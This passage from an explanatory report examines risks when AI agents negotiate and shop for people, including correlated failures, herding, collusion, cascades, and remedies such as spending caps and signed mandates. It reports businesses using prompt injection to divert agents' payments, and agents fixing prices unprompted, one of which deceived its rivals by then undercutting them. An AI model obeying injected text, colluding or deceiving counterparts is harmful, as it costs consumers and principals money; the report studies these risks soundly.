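The number of failures can't fall below zero, so a spread larger than the average means many fairly quiet periods and a few very bad ones. An ordinary event such as a faulty model update can cause this. Suppose a million deals take place each week, and about 0.4% of them fail in 49 weeks out of 50. In the remaining week, an update that reaches every user overnight raises the rate to 5.4%. The average is still 5,000 failures a week, and the correlation between deals in the same week is almost exactly 0.01. But a normal week has about 4,000 failures and the bad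 week has about 54,000. Anyone who planned for the average would have about a tenth of the refund money or support staff they needed in the bad week.

A larger market doesn't solve this problem. If failures are independent, their total becomes more predictable as the market grows, because the spread shrinks relative to it. But with a correlation of 0.01, the spread stays at about 1.4 times the average whether the market has a million deals or ten million. If the household's failures come in clusters, its chance of having at least one falls below 63%, but when it has one, it is more likely to have several.

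Correlated failure happens when many agents fail at once because they share something, such as an update, a prompt template, a price-lookup tool that returns wrong figures, or an input like a sales message that happens to fool one popular model. Agents on the same model may also make similar choices. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Liang and Xu estimated r, so the 0.01 is an illustration. The value would probably be lower in a market whose agents run on many models and update at different times, and higher in one that relies on a single provider.

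### Which of these risks is systemic?

Zhu and colleagues call the risks of automated deals "systemic" in one place and "systematic" in another, but the two words mean different things. A systematic loss falls repeatedly on the same side. Systemic risk is the risk that failures spread or coincide so that the market as a whole is disrupted. (Finance also has the term "systematic risk", for market-wide movements that investors can't avoid by diversifying, which is a separate idea.)

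Regulators use "systemic" narrowly. The handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm both that system and the real economy. The International Association of Deposit Insurers' *Systemic Risk* adds that the disruption comes from an impairment of all or part of the financial system. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2023) describes such a disruption at the height of the 2007–2009 crisis, when market participants became unwilling to make even routine transactions.

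Accumulated loss from independent failures doesn't fit these definitions. Five thousand bad deals in every million may cost a lot, but the number hardly changes from week to week, so a platform can budget for refunds and trading continues. The loss is systematic because it falls on predictable people. Baseline models were involved in 97% of the loss-making supply contracts, and buyers with the smaller budgets made all the over-budget purchases in the consumer sales.

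Users of weaker agents also systematically lose money to users of stronger ones. These losses may become large and unfair, particularly if people with less money use cheaper agents. But every deal goes through and one side's loss is the other side's gain, so the transfer can continue without the market breaking down.

A loss of either kind might grow until it disrupts the market, because people who keep losing may stop trading and merchants whose agents keep selling below cost may go out of business. The systemic event would then be the mass departure or the wave of bankruptcies, and the steady loss would be one of its causes. Calling the loss itself systemic makes it harder to see which remedy applies. Better agents or better checks for the people who are losing would reduce a systematic loss, but they could make correlated failure more likely if they all relied on the same new model.

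Of the three, only correlated failure can be systemic directly, and it isn't always. In the bad week described above, nearly 95% of purchases still went well. For household goods, the failed purchases would lead to many refunds and complaints, far short of what the FCA's definition requires. The same faulty update could meet that definition if it reached agents that order supplies for thousands of firms, or if it scared so many people into switching off their agents that sellers could no longer find buyers.

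*Main concepts*, from Luxembourg's central bank (BCL), includes markets and infrastructure among the things that may be systemically important, so the term isn't limited to banks. Applying it to a marketplace for goods still extends the financial definition, and is reasonable only where other businesses depend on that marketplace.

Agents can fail at the same time because they share a fault, such as one introduced by an update they all received, or they can fail in sequence, as one agent's bad deal leads the next agent into another. *Systemic Risk and the Financial System* discusses a "tsunami" model and a "domino" model of systemic risk, which fit the first and second cases. The variance formula measures how widely the total varies but doesn't distinguish between these cases. The difference matters because stopping the first few bad deals can halt a chain of failures but does little against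 a fault that every agent already has.

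## Which risks appear only when a whole market runs on agents?

Some risks of letting agents bargain hardly show in a single deal. An agent that accepts the first reasonable offer costs the buyer a little, but if most buyers' agents do so, sellers gain more by answering fast than by cutting their prices. Researchers have studied four such risks: agents can herd onto the same products, search badly or fall for manipulation, collude to keep prices high, or set off chain reactions. Collusion has the strongest evidence, because several groups have produced it in simulations without telling the agents to collude. Experiments also show herding and poor search, but researchers have so far only inferred the damage to a market. Chain reactions have disrupted financial markets, but for consumer markets they remain mostly conjecture.

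### Agents that choose the same products

Herding means that many agents make the same choice, so they fail together when it is wrong. The earlier calculation of such failures used an invented correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer, using data from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

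Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. The 60% figure covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it doesn't measure how often one fails when the other does.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real résumés. Up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% or so expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of them may have been rejected everywhere because they were unsuitable, but others may have been rejected because the models made the same mistakes. A small seller that no shopping agent recommends would be in a similar position.

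The evidence on shopping itself comes from an investor, the venture capital firm a16z, which published tests of four shopping agents in November 2026. The tests covered 1,270 requests and 11,307 completed runs. When one agent picked a product, there was a 73% chance that at least one of the other three had picked it too. In nearly a quarter of cases, all four chose the same top product. If both figures count each agent's top pick, two agents agreed between 41% and 57% of the time on average. The article advises businesses on how to sell to agents, so a16z has a reason to present their choices as predictable.

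Agreement is not always a mistake, since four agents that all recommend the best headphones under $150 serve their principals well. It is more worrying if they agree because they look at few products, since they can't recommend a better one outside their shortlist. Meta's agent, Muse, usually started with Meta's own catalog, took at most 50 options from it, and opened about three product pages when it also used a web browser. a16z infers that the other agents search about as narrowly.

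More specific requests reduced the crowding. Agents choosing between two hair stylers picked the cheaper Shark over the Dyson in 91% of cases, but picked the Dyson in 51% of runs when the user had fine or color-treated hair. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that different models gave the same products very different market shares.

Copies of one model are much more alike. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model started building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because their users and information differ. The amount of herding in a market will therefore depend partly on how many people use the same agent. The tests show that agents share errors and default picks, but nobody has yet shown that this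 has caused a shortage or driven good sellers out of a real market.

### Poor search and manipulation

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) built a simulated market to test whether agents find good deals when they have to search for them. They gave each of 100 customers an assistant agent and each of 300 businesses a service agent. The invented businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. An assistant could search, message businesses, receive priced proposals and pay. The researchers told it to meet all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

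The researchers measured consumer welfare by adding up each customer's gain, which is the value of the order minus its price. They valued an order at twice its average price if it met all the customer's requirements, and at nothing if it missed any. Suppose the average price is $11 and the customer wants live music. A $10 order from a restaurant with live music is a gain of 22 − 10 = $12, while the same order from a restaurant without it is a loss of $10. Real customers would rarely be so strict, so the measure probably exaggerates the welfare lost to near misses.

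Welfare varied with both the model and the search tool. When each assistant received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible welfare. With an ordinary word-matching search, the commercial models did worse, but still better than a shopper who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without knowing its amenities. Smaller open models lost much more welfare when they had to search for themselves. Qwen3-14B did badly either way. It sometimes stopped before paying, criticized its own wrong actions while carrying them out, or bought too much.

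When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figure may not reflect its best performance. Most assistants still contacted only a few businesses. Gemini contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

Every model favored whichever proposal arrived first, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and in many cases they almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, though in their mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, it was about 4.5 times (60% against 13%). In a related test of whether the order of search results mattered, the three businesses were identical. If they were also identical in the proposal test, customers lost nothing by accepting the first offer, but they would lose money in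 a market where a better offer would have come later.

The market-level risk is that sellers may have less reason to cut prices. A restaurant that cuts its price gains little if customers' agents have already paid someone else, so it would do better to buy faster software. Prices could then stay high even without coordination among sellers. The argument is sound given the agents' behavior, but Bansal and colleagues did not test it, because the businesses in their market did not adapt.

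They also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions, using invented awards, fake customer numbers, alarming claims about rivals' food, or prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the cheating business. Because many agents read the same text, it can cause correlated failure, whereas an ordinary confidence trick has to fool buyers one at a time.

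Newer agents seem more careful. In a16z's comparisons of 275 real shop listings, agents recommended the more trusted seller over a cheaper one 72% of the time and avoided discounts of more than 50%. Anthropic tested whether Claude models would notice that one of four sources kept lying about which route was faster. When that source lied most often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. The tests suggest that models get harder to manipulate as they improve, but users of cheaper models stay exposed for longer.

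### Sellers' agents that keep prices high

Suppose three sellers buy the same drink for $1.50, and 300 customers a day buy from whoever is cheapest. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and earns $65. A seller who drops to $2.14 sells all 300 and earns $192. If everyone reasons this way, the price falls towards $1.50. A high price lasts only if each seller expects undercutting to start a price war and cares enough about later profits.

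The condition is easy to calculate. Let n sellers share a profit of 1 a day, and let d be the discount factor, the same measure of patience as in Rubinstein's bargaining model. Keeping the price up is worth 1/n every day, or (1/n) / (1 − d) in total. Undercutting earns about 1 once and nothing afterwards, if the price war destroys all later profit. So the high price holds when

d ≥ 1 − 1/n,

which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five. The more sellers there are, the more patient they have to be.

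Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, had three agents run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email one another under pseudonyms (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its two rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money.

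The agents' goal in the benchmark is to end up with as much money as possible, and Andon Labs did not have to suggest price-fixing to them. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes an earlier round in which Claude Opus 4.6 fixed the price of bottled water at $3 with one rival. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) quotes its private comment afterwards: "my pricing coordination worked."

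Price cartels have not declined steadily with newer models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined them, though less than its predecessors. The later Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

Anthropic found something similar in groups of three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with equal costs also charge the same price when they compete fiercely.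 Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the matched prices were.

Other experiments show more clearly that sellers need not communicate to keep prices high. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), a peer-reviewed study of simpler pricing software, found that learning algorithms consistently arrived at prices above the competitive level. When a rival cut its price, the algorithms punished the cut for a while and then gradually returned to the high price.

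Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4. Two agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. The top priority in their instructions was to "maximize the user's profit in the long run". The instructions did not mention cooperation or retaliation, and did not say that the rival was also a machine. Each agent received only past prices and its own sales and profits.

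Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the prompt, and prices rose above the competitive level with both. With the version that repeated that profit was the goal, the two sellers' profits came close to what a single monopolist would have earned. Prices were lower with the version that included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. A firm could therefore raise its prices unintentionally through the wording of its prompt. To test the cause, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. Their 2026 revision reports that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2. Simulations by Neves and Bussmann (Stanford Computational Antitrust, 2026) gave similar results.

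These results come from similar agents in small markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents built on DeepSeek-R1 and changed one condition at a time.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
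| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents of different size (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 21% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, and so did adding a fourth or fifth seller. The 36% for three sellers doesn't fit the simple condition above, under which a third seller makes a high price harder to keep. A capability gap, measured here by model size, made almost no difference. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed it, so buyers can face the same high price even when two sellers' agents are unequal in strength.

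Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to its pricing. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had agents sell identical goods, where competition should be fiercest. Agents that chose a new price every period from a full record of both sellers' prices kept prices high. Agents that updated their plans every 25 periods, from a summary of their results, moved towards the competitive price when they faced a copy of themselves. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an inspector who reads only the prompt and the model's name could miss what determines the price.

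The evidence from real markets concerns pricing software in general, not language models. Keppo and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues (2024), who found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose only where all local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. This would be expected if the algorithms had learned not to undercut one another. Fish and colleagues cite evidence that firms using AI for pricing raised their markups faster, but better knowledge of what customers will pay could also explain this.

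It is well established that sellers' agents can collude in simulations without being told to, and they could plausibly do so in real markets with two or three sellers. But the pricing experiments by Fish's and Keppo's groups used a formula in place of customers, so no buyer's agent compared shops or haggled. Buyers' agents that compared every offer would make undercutting more rewarding and collusion harder to sustain, while agents that took the first offer would have the opposite effect.

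### Chain reactions

In a cascade, one agent's action changes a price or some other signal, and other agents' reactions push it further in the same direction. The best-documented example involved automated traders, long before agents ran on language models. On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staffs of two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructs this flash crash.

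At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. Their trading increased the volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900. If rapid reselling raised the volume to 20,000, it would try to sell 1,800, although no new long-term buyer had appeared.

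In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders accounted for more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and the price steadied and began to recover. Meanwhile, many automated traders in individual shares had stopped trading because of the sudden price movements. With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from the shares' prices minutes earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000.

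The regulators' account didn't settle the cause. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the same futures market, including on that day, by placing orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. Whoever started the fall, the program was reacting to a signal that other programs' reactions had inflated.

That kind of loop has also occurred in a consumer market. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking millions of dollars for the textbook *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the higher one peaked at almost $23.7 million. Neither rule would have made prices keep climbing if the other seller's price had been fixed. The damage was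 slight because nobody had to buy the book.

A crash like the one in 2010 seems unlikely in ordinary shopping. Traders may sell because a price is falling, but a shopper whose agent has just bought a snowboard doesn't sell it when snowboards get cheaper. Lower prices also attract buyers, which slows the fall. And because goods take days to arrive, a shop has time to notice an absurd order and cancel it. These safeguards are weaker where agents buy to resell, as with event tickets, or hurry to buy because stock is running low.

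Congestion is a more plausible risk than a crash. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent had reason to ask more often because the others did. Agents competing for restocked goods or repair appointments might behave the same way. Popular products could also become more popular if agents choose partly by reviews and their purchases bring in more reviews. So far, the evidence for cascades between shopping agents consists of analogies like these.

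### What a market of agents could gain

The economic case for agents begins with deals that people skip because the effort isn't worth it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could greatly reduce the cost of finding a counterpart, comparing offers and agreeing on terms. Suppose a used lamp is worth $8 to its owner and $16 to a buyer, and each would spend $5 worth of time arranging a sale. The $10 of time exceeds the $8 surplus, so they don't trade. If agents do the work for 25 cents a side, the trade goes ahead and the two gain $7.50 between them. This gain doesn't have to come at anyone's expense, unlike the better price that a stronger agent wins from the other side.

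Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems, such as congestion when sending an inquiry takes almost no effort, and they leave the overall effect an open question. The experiments offer some evidence of benefits. Agents in Anthropic's office market closed many deals after only short interviews with the people they represented, though there was no market without agents for comparison. In Microsoft's simulation, agents that asked businesses about their amenities found better matches than a shopper who knew only the menus and prices. In the scaling study by Zhang and colleagues, more capable agents captured more of the possible joint gain.

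People who do not use an agent may gain too. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played the chip-trading game from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* in groups of three. Each group played once with each of three kinds of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash: an Advisor that suggested a move, a Coach that commented on the player's own plan, and a Delegate that made the move itself. Players could ignore the help and couldn't see whether the others used it.

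Only access to the Delegate seemed to raise the group's total. Groups with it reached about 62% of the highest possible gain, compared with 54% for people who played without AI in the earlier experiment. The p-value for this difference was 0.033, or 0.10 after correcting for the three kinds of help tested. Players still preferred the Advisor, by 44% to 19%, mostly because it left them in control.

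People in the Delegate games who never used the AI to make an offer gained 21.6% more than people in the earlier experiment, and slightly more than the players who did use the Delegate. Zhu, Thain and colleagues call this benefit robust in their introduction, but the evidence is weaker than that, with a p-value of 0.054, or 0.16 after correction. Players also chose whether to use the agent, so the better bargainers may have preferred to play alone. The Advisor games give another reason for doubt, because they had about as many accepted AI-made offers of similar quality, but people who did not use the Advisor gained nothing.

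The finding is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't prove that one person's agent helps the people it bargains with. The kind of agent probably matters too. Language models made generous offers in the earlier experiment with this game, which benefits whoever accepts. An agent built to drive a hard bargain over a single price would have less to offer the other side.

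## What would protect the weaker side and the market?

Most proposals for making bargaining between agents safer address only one problem. A spending limit stops an agent from going over budget but doesn't make it a better negotiator. Giving everyone a stronger agent doesn't show that the agent on the other side has permission to buy. The proposals are also at different stages. Spending limits are ordinary software, while certification of agents is still an idea without an agreed test.

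### Checks outside the model

Suppose the chair's buyer, whose limit is $70, uses an agent that agrees to pay $75. If the software that holds his card details refuses any payment above $70, the purchase fails, however persuasive the seller's agent was. This works because the buyer's agent can't change the software's limit.

His agent then returns to the seller and agrees on $69, which passes the check. The buyer is $1 better off than without the chair. But the seller would have accepted anything above $30, and an even split would have been $50. The check has prevented a $5 loss, but the buyer still pays $19 more than he would under an even split.

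Lowering the cap to $55 would block the $69 deal. It would also block a purchase from another seller with a $60 minimum, a deal that could leave the buyer up to $10 better off. A cap therefore works best at the buyer's true reservation price, though it can't improve the bargaining there.

The seller's equivalent is a price floor. The software should take the floor from the seller's own records, because an agent can recall or calculate it incorrectly. Verifying the cost helps, but the floor should be the lowest price the shop would accept today, which may sensibly be below cost if the shop is clearing old stock.

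Requiring human approval for deals above a threshold catches mistakes that a price limit can't. The participant in Anthropic's office market who ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already had would have refused it. Approval is less useful against a poor price. Someone asked to approve a chair at "$69, within your limit" has little reason to refuse unless the request also lists what similar chairs sold for.

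Approval also takes attention. A household that confirms all of its 200 purchases a year will probably stop reading the requests. A threshold that requires approval for one purchase in ten would cut the requests to 20. Principals may raise the threshold when a slow answer means losing the item. In its work on groups of agents, Anthropic argues more broadly that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, and that agents may soon deal with one another too often for that to hold.

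Outside checks also protect the market because they don't share the model's faults. If an update makes a million agents overpay, their budget caps still limit what they spend. This protection is weaker where one platform supplies both the agents and the caps, since a single error could make both fail.

### Disclosure, and a duty to seek the best price

An agent can respect every limit and still bargain much worse than its counterpart, and its principal may not notice. The simplest remedy is to tell people which model represents them and how well it bargains. Sharing this information with merchants is risky, because strong seller's agents earn more from weak buyer's agents, and merchants would see which customers to press hardest.

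A principal needs to know whose interests its agent serves as well as how strongly it bargains. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose interests an agent may serve without its user's knowledge. An agent could score highly on a negotiation benchmark and still steer its user towards an advertiser's products.

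Anthropic's report on its book exchange compares agents with human representatives. According to Realtid's summary, a US stockbroker has to seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, requires stockbrokers to use "reasonable diligence" in finding the best market, so a broker doesn't break the rule merely because a better price appears later. The duty is practical because share prices are public, and anyone can compare a trade with the quotes at that moment. A new phone also has many comparable listings, but a ten-year-old folding bike doesn't. Celine's bike sold for $38 in one of Anthropic's markets and $65 in another, and nobody could have looked up the best available price.

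A duty of this kind would therefore be easier to enforce on searching than on haggling. An inspector can check whether an agent compared other sellers of the same phone, but proving that it conceded too early in one conversation is much harder. A provider's average over thousands of deals might still show a pattern of early concessions. A marketplace that supplies both agents would owe the seller the highest price and the buyer the lowest, so it would have to keep the two agents, and what each knows, strictly apart.

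### Who would certify an agent?

Each possible tester has a drawback. A vendor has full access to its model but also a reason to report favorable results. A marketplace sees real deals but may own one of the competing agents. An independent laboratory or a regulator is more credible but would need access to every new version.

A certificate for bargaining agents could reasonably report the average share of the surplus an agent wins in each role, counting failed negotiations as zero, and, separately, how often it violates its constraints. The certificate would apply only to the version tested, with its prompt and surrounding software. People's skills change slowly enough for a licence to last for years, but vendors replace models every few months. If the test were public, vendors could also train their models on it.

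Testing whether agents understand their clients suits certifying a product better than checking an individual agent. Anthropic ran such a test in the book exchange, where agents matched participants' rankings on 61% of pairs of books. The average across all participants is convincing, but each person ranked only ten books, and an agent that ranked them at random would do as well roughly one time in four. One person's result therefore can't show that the agent understood that person. For 61% agreement to be unlikely by chance, the person would have to rank about 30 items, which few customers would do.

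### Strong agents for everyone

Wider access to strong agents would reduce the gap directly. NDTV Profit reports that Vaccaro, who ran the competition between prompts, told the Financial Times that agents could give people who can't afford a professional negotiator similar expertise. She also warned that wealthier people and organizations will gain a bigger advantage if the best systems stay mainly with them.

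The remedy is much less effective when both sides upgrade. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 on both sides increased total profit by about $100, and the seller got all of it. The buyer earned $48 less, a drop that could be due to chance.

That result comes from one pair of models, and GPT-5.2 seems to sell better than it buys. A model that buys better than it sells might have left the seller with nothing extra. If price is the only issue and the agents would have reached a deal anyway, equal upgrades on both sides create no value, and both principals pay for them. Stocker and Lehr raise the possibility of an arms race in such upgrades, which would favor those with more computing power, data and skill.

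Access to a strong agent is still worth having when the other side already has one. It limits what the other side can take, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party ends up better off than before anyone had an agent.

### Choosing an agent as a game

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) treats the choice of agent as a game played before any bargaining. Each side picks a model, a prompt and tools, and how well its choice works depends on the other side's.

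In their example, two firms negotiate a contract. Firm 1 chooses between a strong model and a cheap one. Firm 2 has the same choice and can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Stronger models increase the surplus but cost more. The tool makes bargaining more efficient and shifts bargaining power to Firm 2. The table shows two of Firm 2's four options, with Firm 1's payoff first in each cell. The payoffs are invented and account for the cost of the agents.

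| | Firm 2: strong model, no tool | Firm 2: cheap model with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: strong model | 3.91, 4.23 | 2.51, 5.04 |
| Firm 1: cheap model | 4.84, 2.24 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Firm 1 does better with the cheap model whatever Firm 2 picks. It gets 4.84 instead of 3.91 if Firm 2 uses the strong model, and 3.90 instead of 2.51 if Firm 2 uses the cheap model with the tool. Firm 2 likewise does better with the cheap model and the tool whatever Firm 1 picks, getting 5.04 instead of 4.23 against the strong model and 3.90 instead of 2.24 against the cheap one. So both end up with 3.90, although two strong models without the tool would have given them 3.91 and 4.23. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but Firm 2 loses 0.33 and Firm 1 only 0.01.

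Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator, such as the platform hosting the bargaining, change the available choices before the agents meet. The bluntest method is to ban the tool. Both firms then choose cheap models and earn 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest of any combination in the full game. But Firm 2 earns 0.05 less than without the ban, so it has a reason to object, and neither firm buys a strong model.

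A fee is gentler than a ban. Once Firm 1 has a cheap model, the tool is worth only 0.05 to Firm 2, so any fee above that would produce the same result as the ban. Sometimes a promised payment is enough. Suppose two firms have to choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents' messages. If both choose language, they earn 5 and 3. If both choose the structured format, they earn 3 and 5. If they choose differently, the agents misunderstand each other and both firms lose 2. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to whichever firm chooses language when the other doesn't. If the firms believe the promise, language is the better choice for each whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay.

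The mediator can also make private recommendations. It could toss a coin to pick a format and recommend that format to both firms. Each firm would then get an average payoff of 4, and neither would gain by ignoring the advice. Finally, a platform that knows more than the firms about what users want can influence the firms' choices by deciding what information to release.

The paper also tests mediation on existing data, in which 13 models from several companies had bargained by alternating offers. Without a mediator, one side's best choice was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other's was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a combined payoff of about 0.073. Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, raised the combined payoff by about 11%. The exclusion was necessary because both sides could otherwise settle on Gemini 1.5 Flash and do worse than with no restriction.

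Recommending pairs of models to the two sides, and giving both sides vouchers if they both followed the advice, raised their combined payoff by about 30%. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original payoff. If the 30% includes the vouchers as income, the net gain is about 20%.

The example with Gemini 1.5 Flash shows how much a mediator has to know. The researchers had a full table of payoffs for every pair of models, all from 2024 and 2025. A platform in late 2026 would have to rebuild such a table after every release. It would also have to keep its own interests out of the choice, even though a rule that allows only one company's models benefits that company. The mediator's objective matters too, because a mediator that maximized the combined payoff of several competing sellers and left out their customers would be running a cartel. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can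 harm outsiders, and they suggest including affected parties in the model as players.

### Signed mandates

A seller's agent also needs a way to verify that the buyer's agent represents a real person and has permission to pay. According to Realtid's account of the Financial Times story, Anthropic has explored having the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

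Payment companies already use something similar. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partners. Under the protocol, a person signs the exact basket and price if they are present for the purchase. Otherwise, they sign an instruction beforehand with conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent can complete the purchase once an offer meets them. The signatures are cryptographic, so any later change to the signed terms is detectable. In a dispute, the bank can see what the person authorized.

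Other proposals deal with identity. In Kern (2026), *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, the head of a car-buying company mentions the Personal Agent Protocol. Meta and Sierra, a maker of customer-service agents, are developing it so that businesses can recognize authorized agents. Albayaydh and Zhao note that Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google introduced for messages between agents, now has signed descriptions of agents, called Agent Cards, that make impersonation harder.

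A mandate can weaken its owner's bargaining position if the other side can read it. If the chair buyer's mandate allows up to $70 and the seller's agent can see that limit, the price will probably be $70. The payment processor should be able to check the limit without showing it to the seller. A mandate also wouldn't stop the buyer's agent from paying $69 for the chair, because it proves only that the agent had permission to pay that much.

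### Rules that software can verify

Albayaydh and Zhao proposed in August 2026 that software should also check the negotiation itself. They point out that the A2A protocol, which more than 150 organizations have adopted, specifies how agents exchange messages but doesn't check whether their bargaining is sound. In their system, every message must be an offer, an acceptance or a rejection, with required fields. An acceptance must name the offer it accepts, which removes most doubt about whether the agents agreed.

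A program between the two agents checks each message before delivering it. It returns messages that break a firm rule, for example by naming a deadline that has passed. It delivers suspicious messages with a warning and logs everything.

With this system, two Llama models each closed all 30 of their negotiations, but their deals reached only 78% and 83% of the best joint value. Splitting both goods in half would have produced 75%. Most of the larger model's improvement came from the fixed message format: its deals averaged 83.5% with the format alone and 82.8% with the checks added. The checks made results more consistent, especially for the smaller model, but had no clear effect on the average. Like a budget cap, they let through deals that were legal but poor.

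A rule meant to catch confused agents can easily restrict normal bargaining. One such rule requires an agent to give a reason code if it makes its offer worse for itself two turns in a row. A seller who comes down from $65 to $60 and then to $55 would need a code, even though such concessions are normal.

A second experiment tested an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, so the last should bid 90 and pay 65. The larger Llama model bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. The smaller one did so once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Both models won every auction, so the smaller one's mistakes cost nothing. But a bid of 75 would have lost to a rival's bid of 80, and a bid of 100 could have left the agent paying more than 90. Good rules therefore don't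 ensure that every model plays well, and a firm that changes its model should test it again.

### Norms for how agents bargain

Anthropic is consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026). Two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wants to learn how lawyers advocate for a client while respecting a fair outcome. The agents might haggle over a purchase, settle a dispute with customer service or seek a better salary offer. Anthropic calls the subject "negotiating norms", NDTV Profit reports. The company is also considering how often an agent should consult its principal, and how wary it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid", a word quoted by Realtid. This account rests on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

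The comparison with lawyers doesn't settle how fair an agent should be to the other side. Lawyers on both sides follow the same professional rules and can lose their licence for breaking them. If only one vendor's agents try to be fair, their principals lose money to those using other vendors' agents. Fairness also conflicts with a duty to seek the best price, since when only price is being negotiated, each dollar left to the counterpart comes from the principal. And if the same model bargains for both sides, its vendor's idea of a fair outcome could largely determine the split.

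### Whom does an agent's deal bind?

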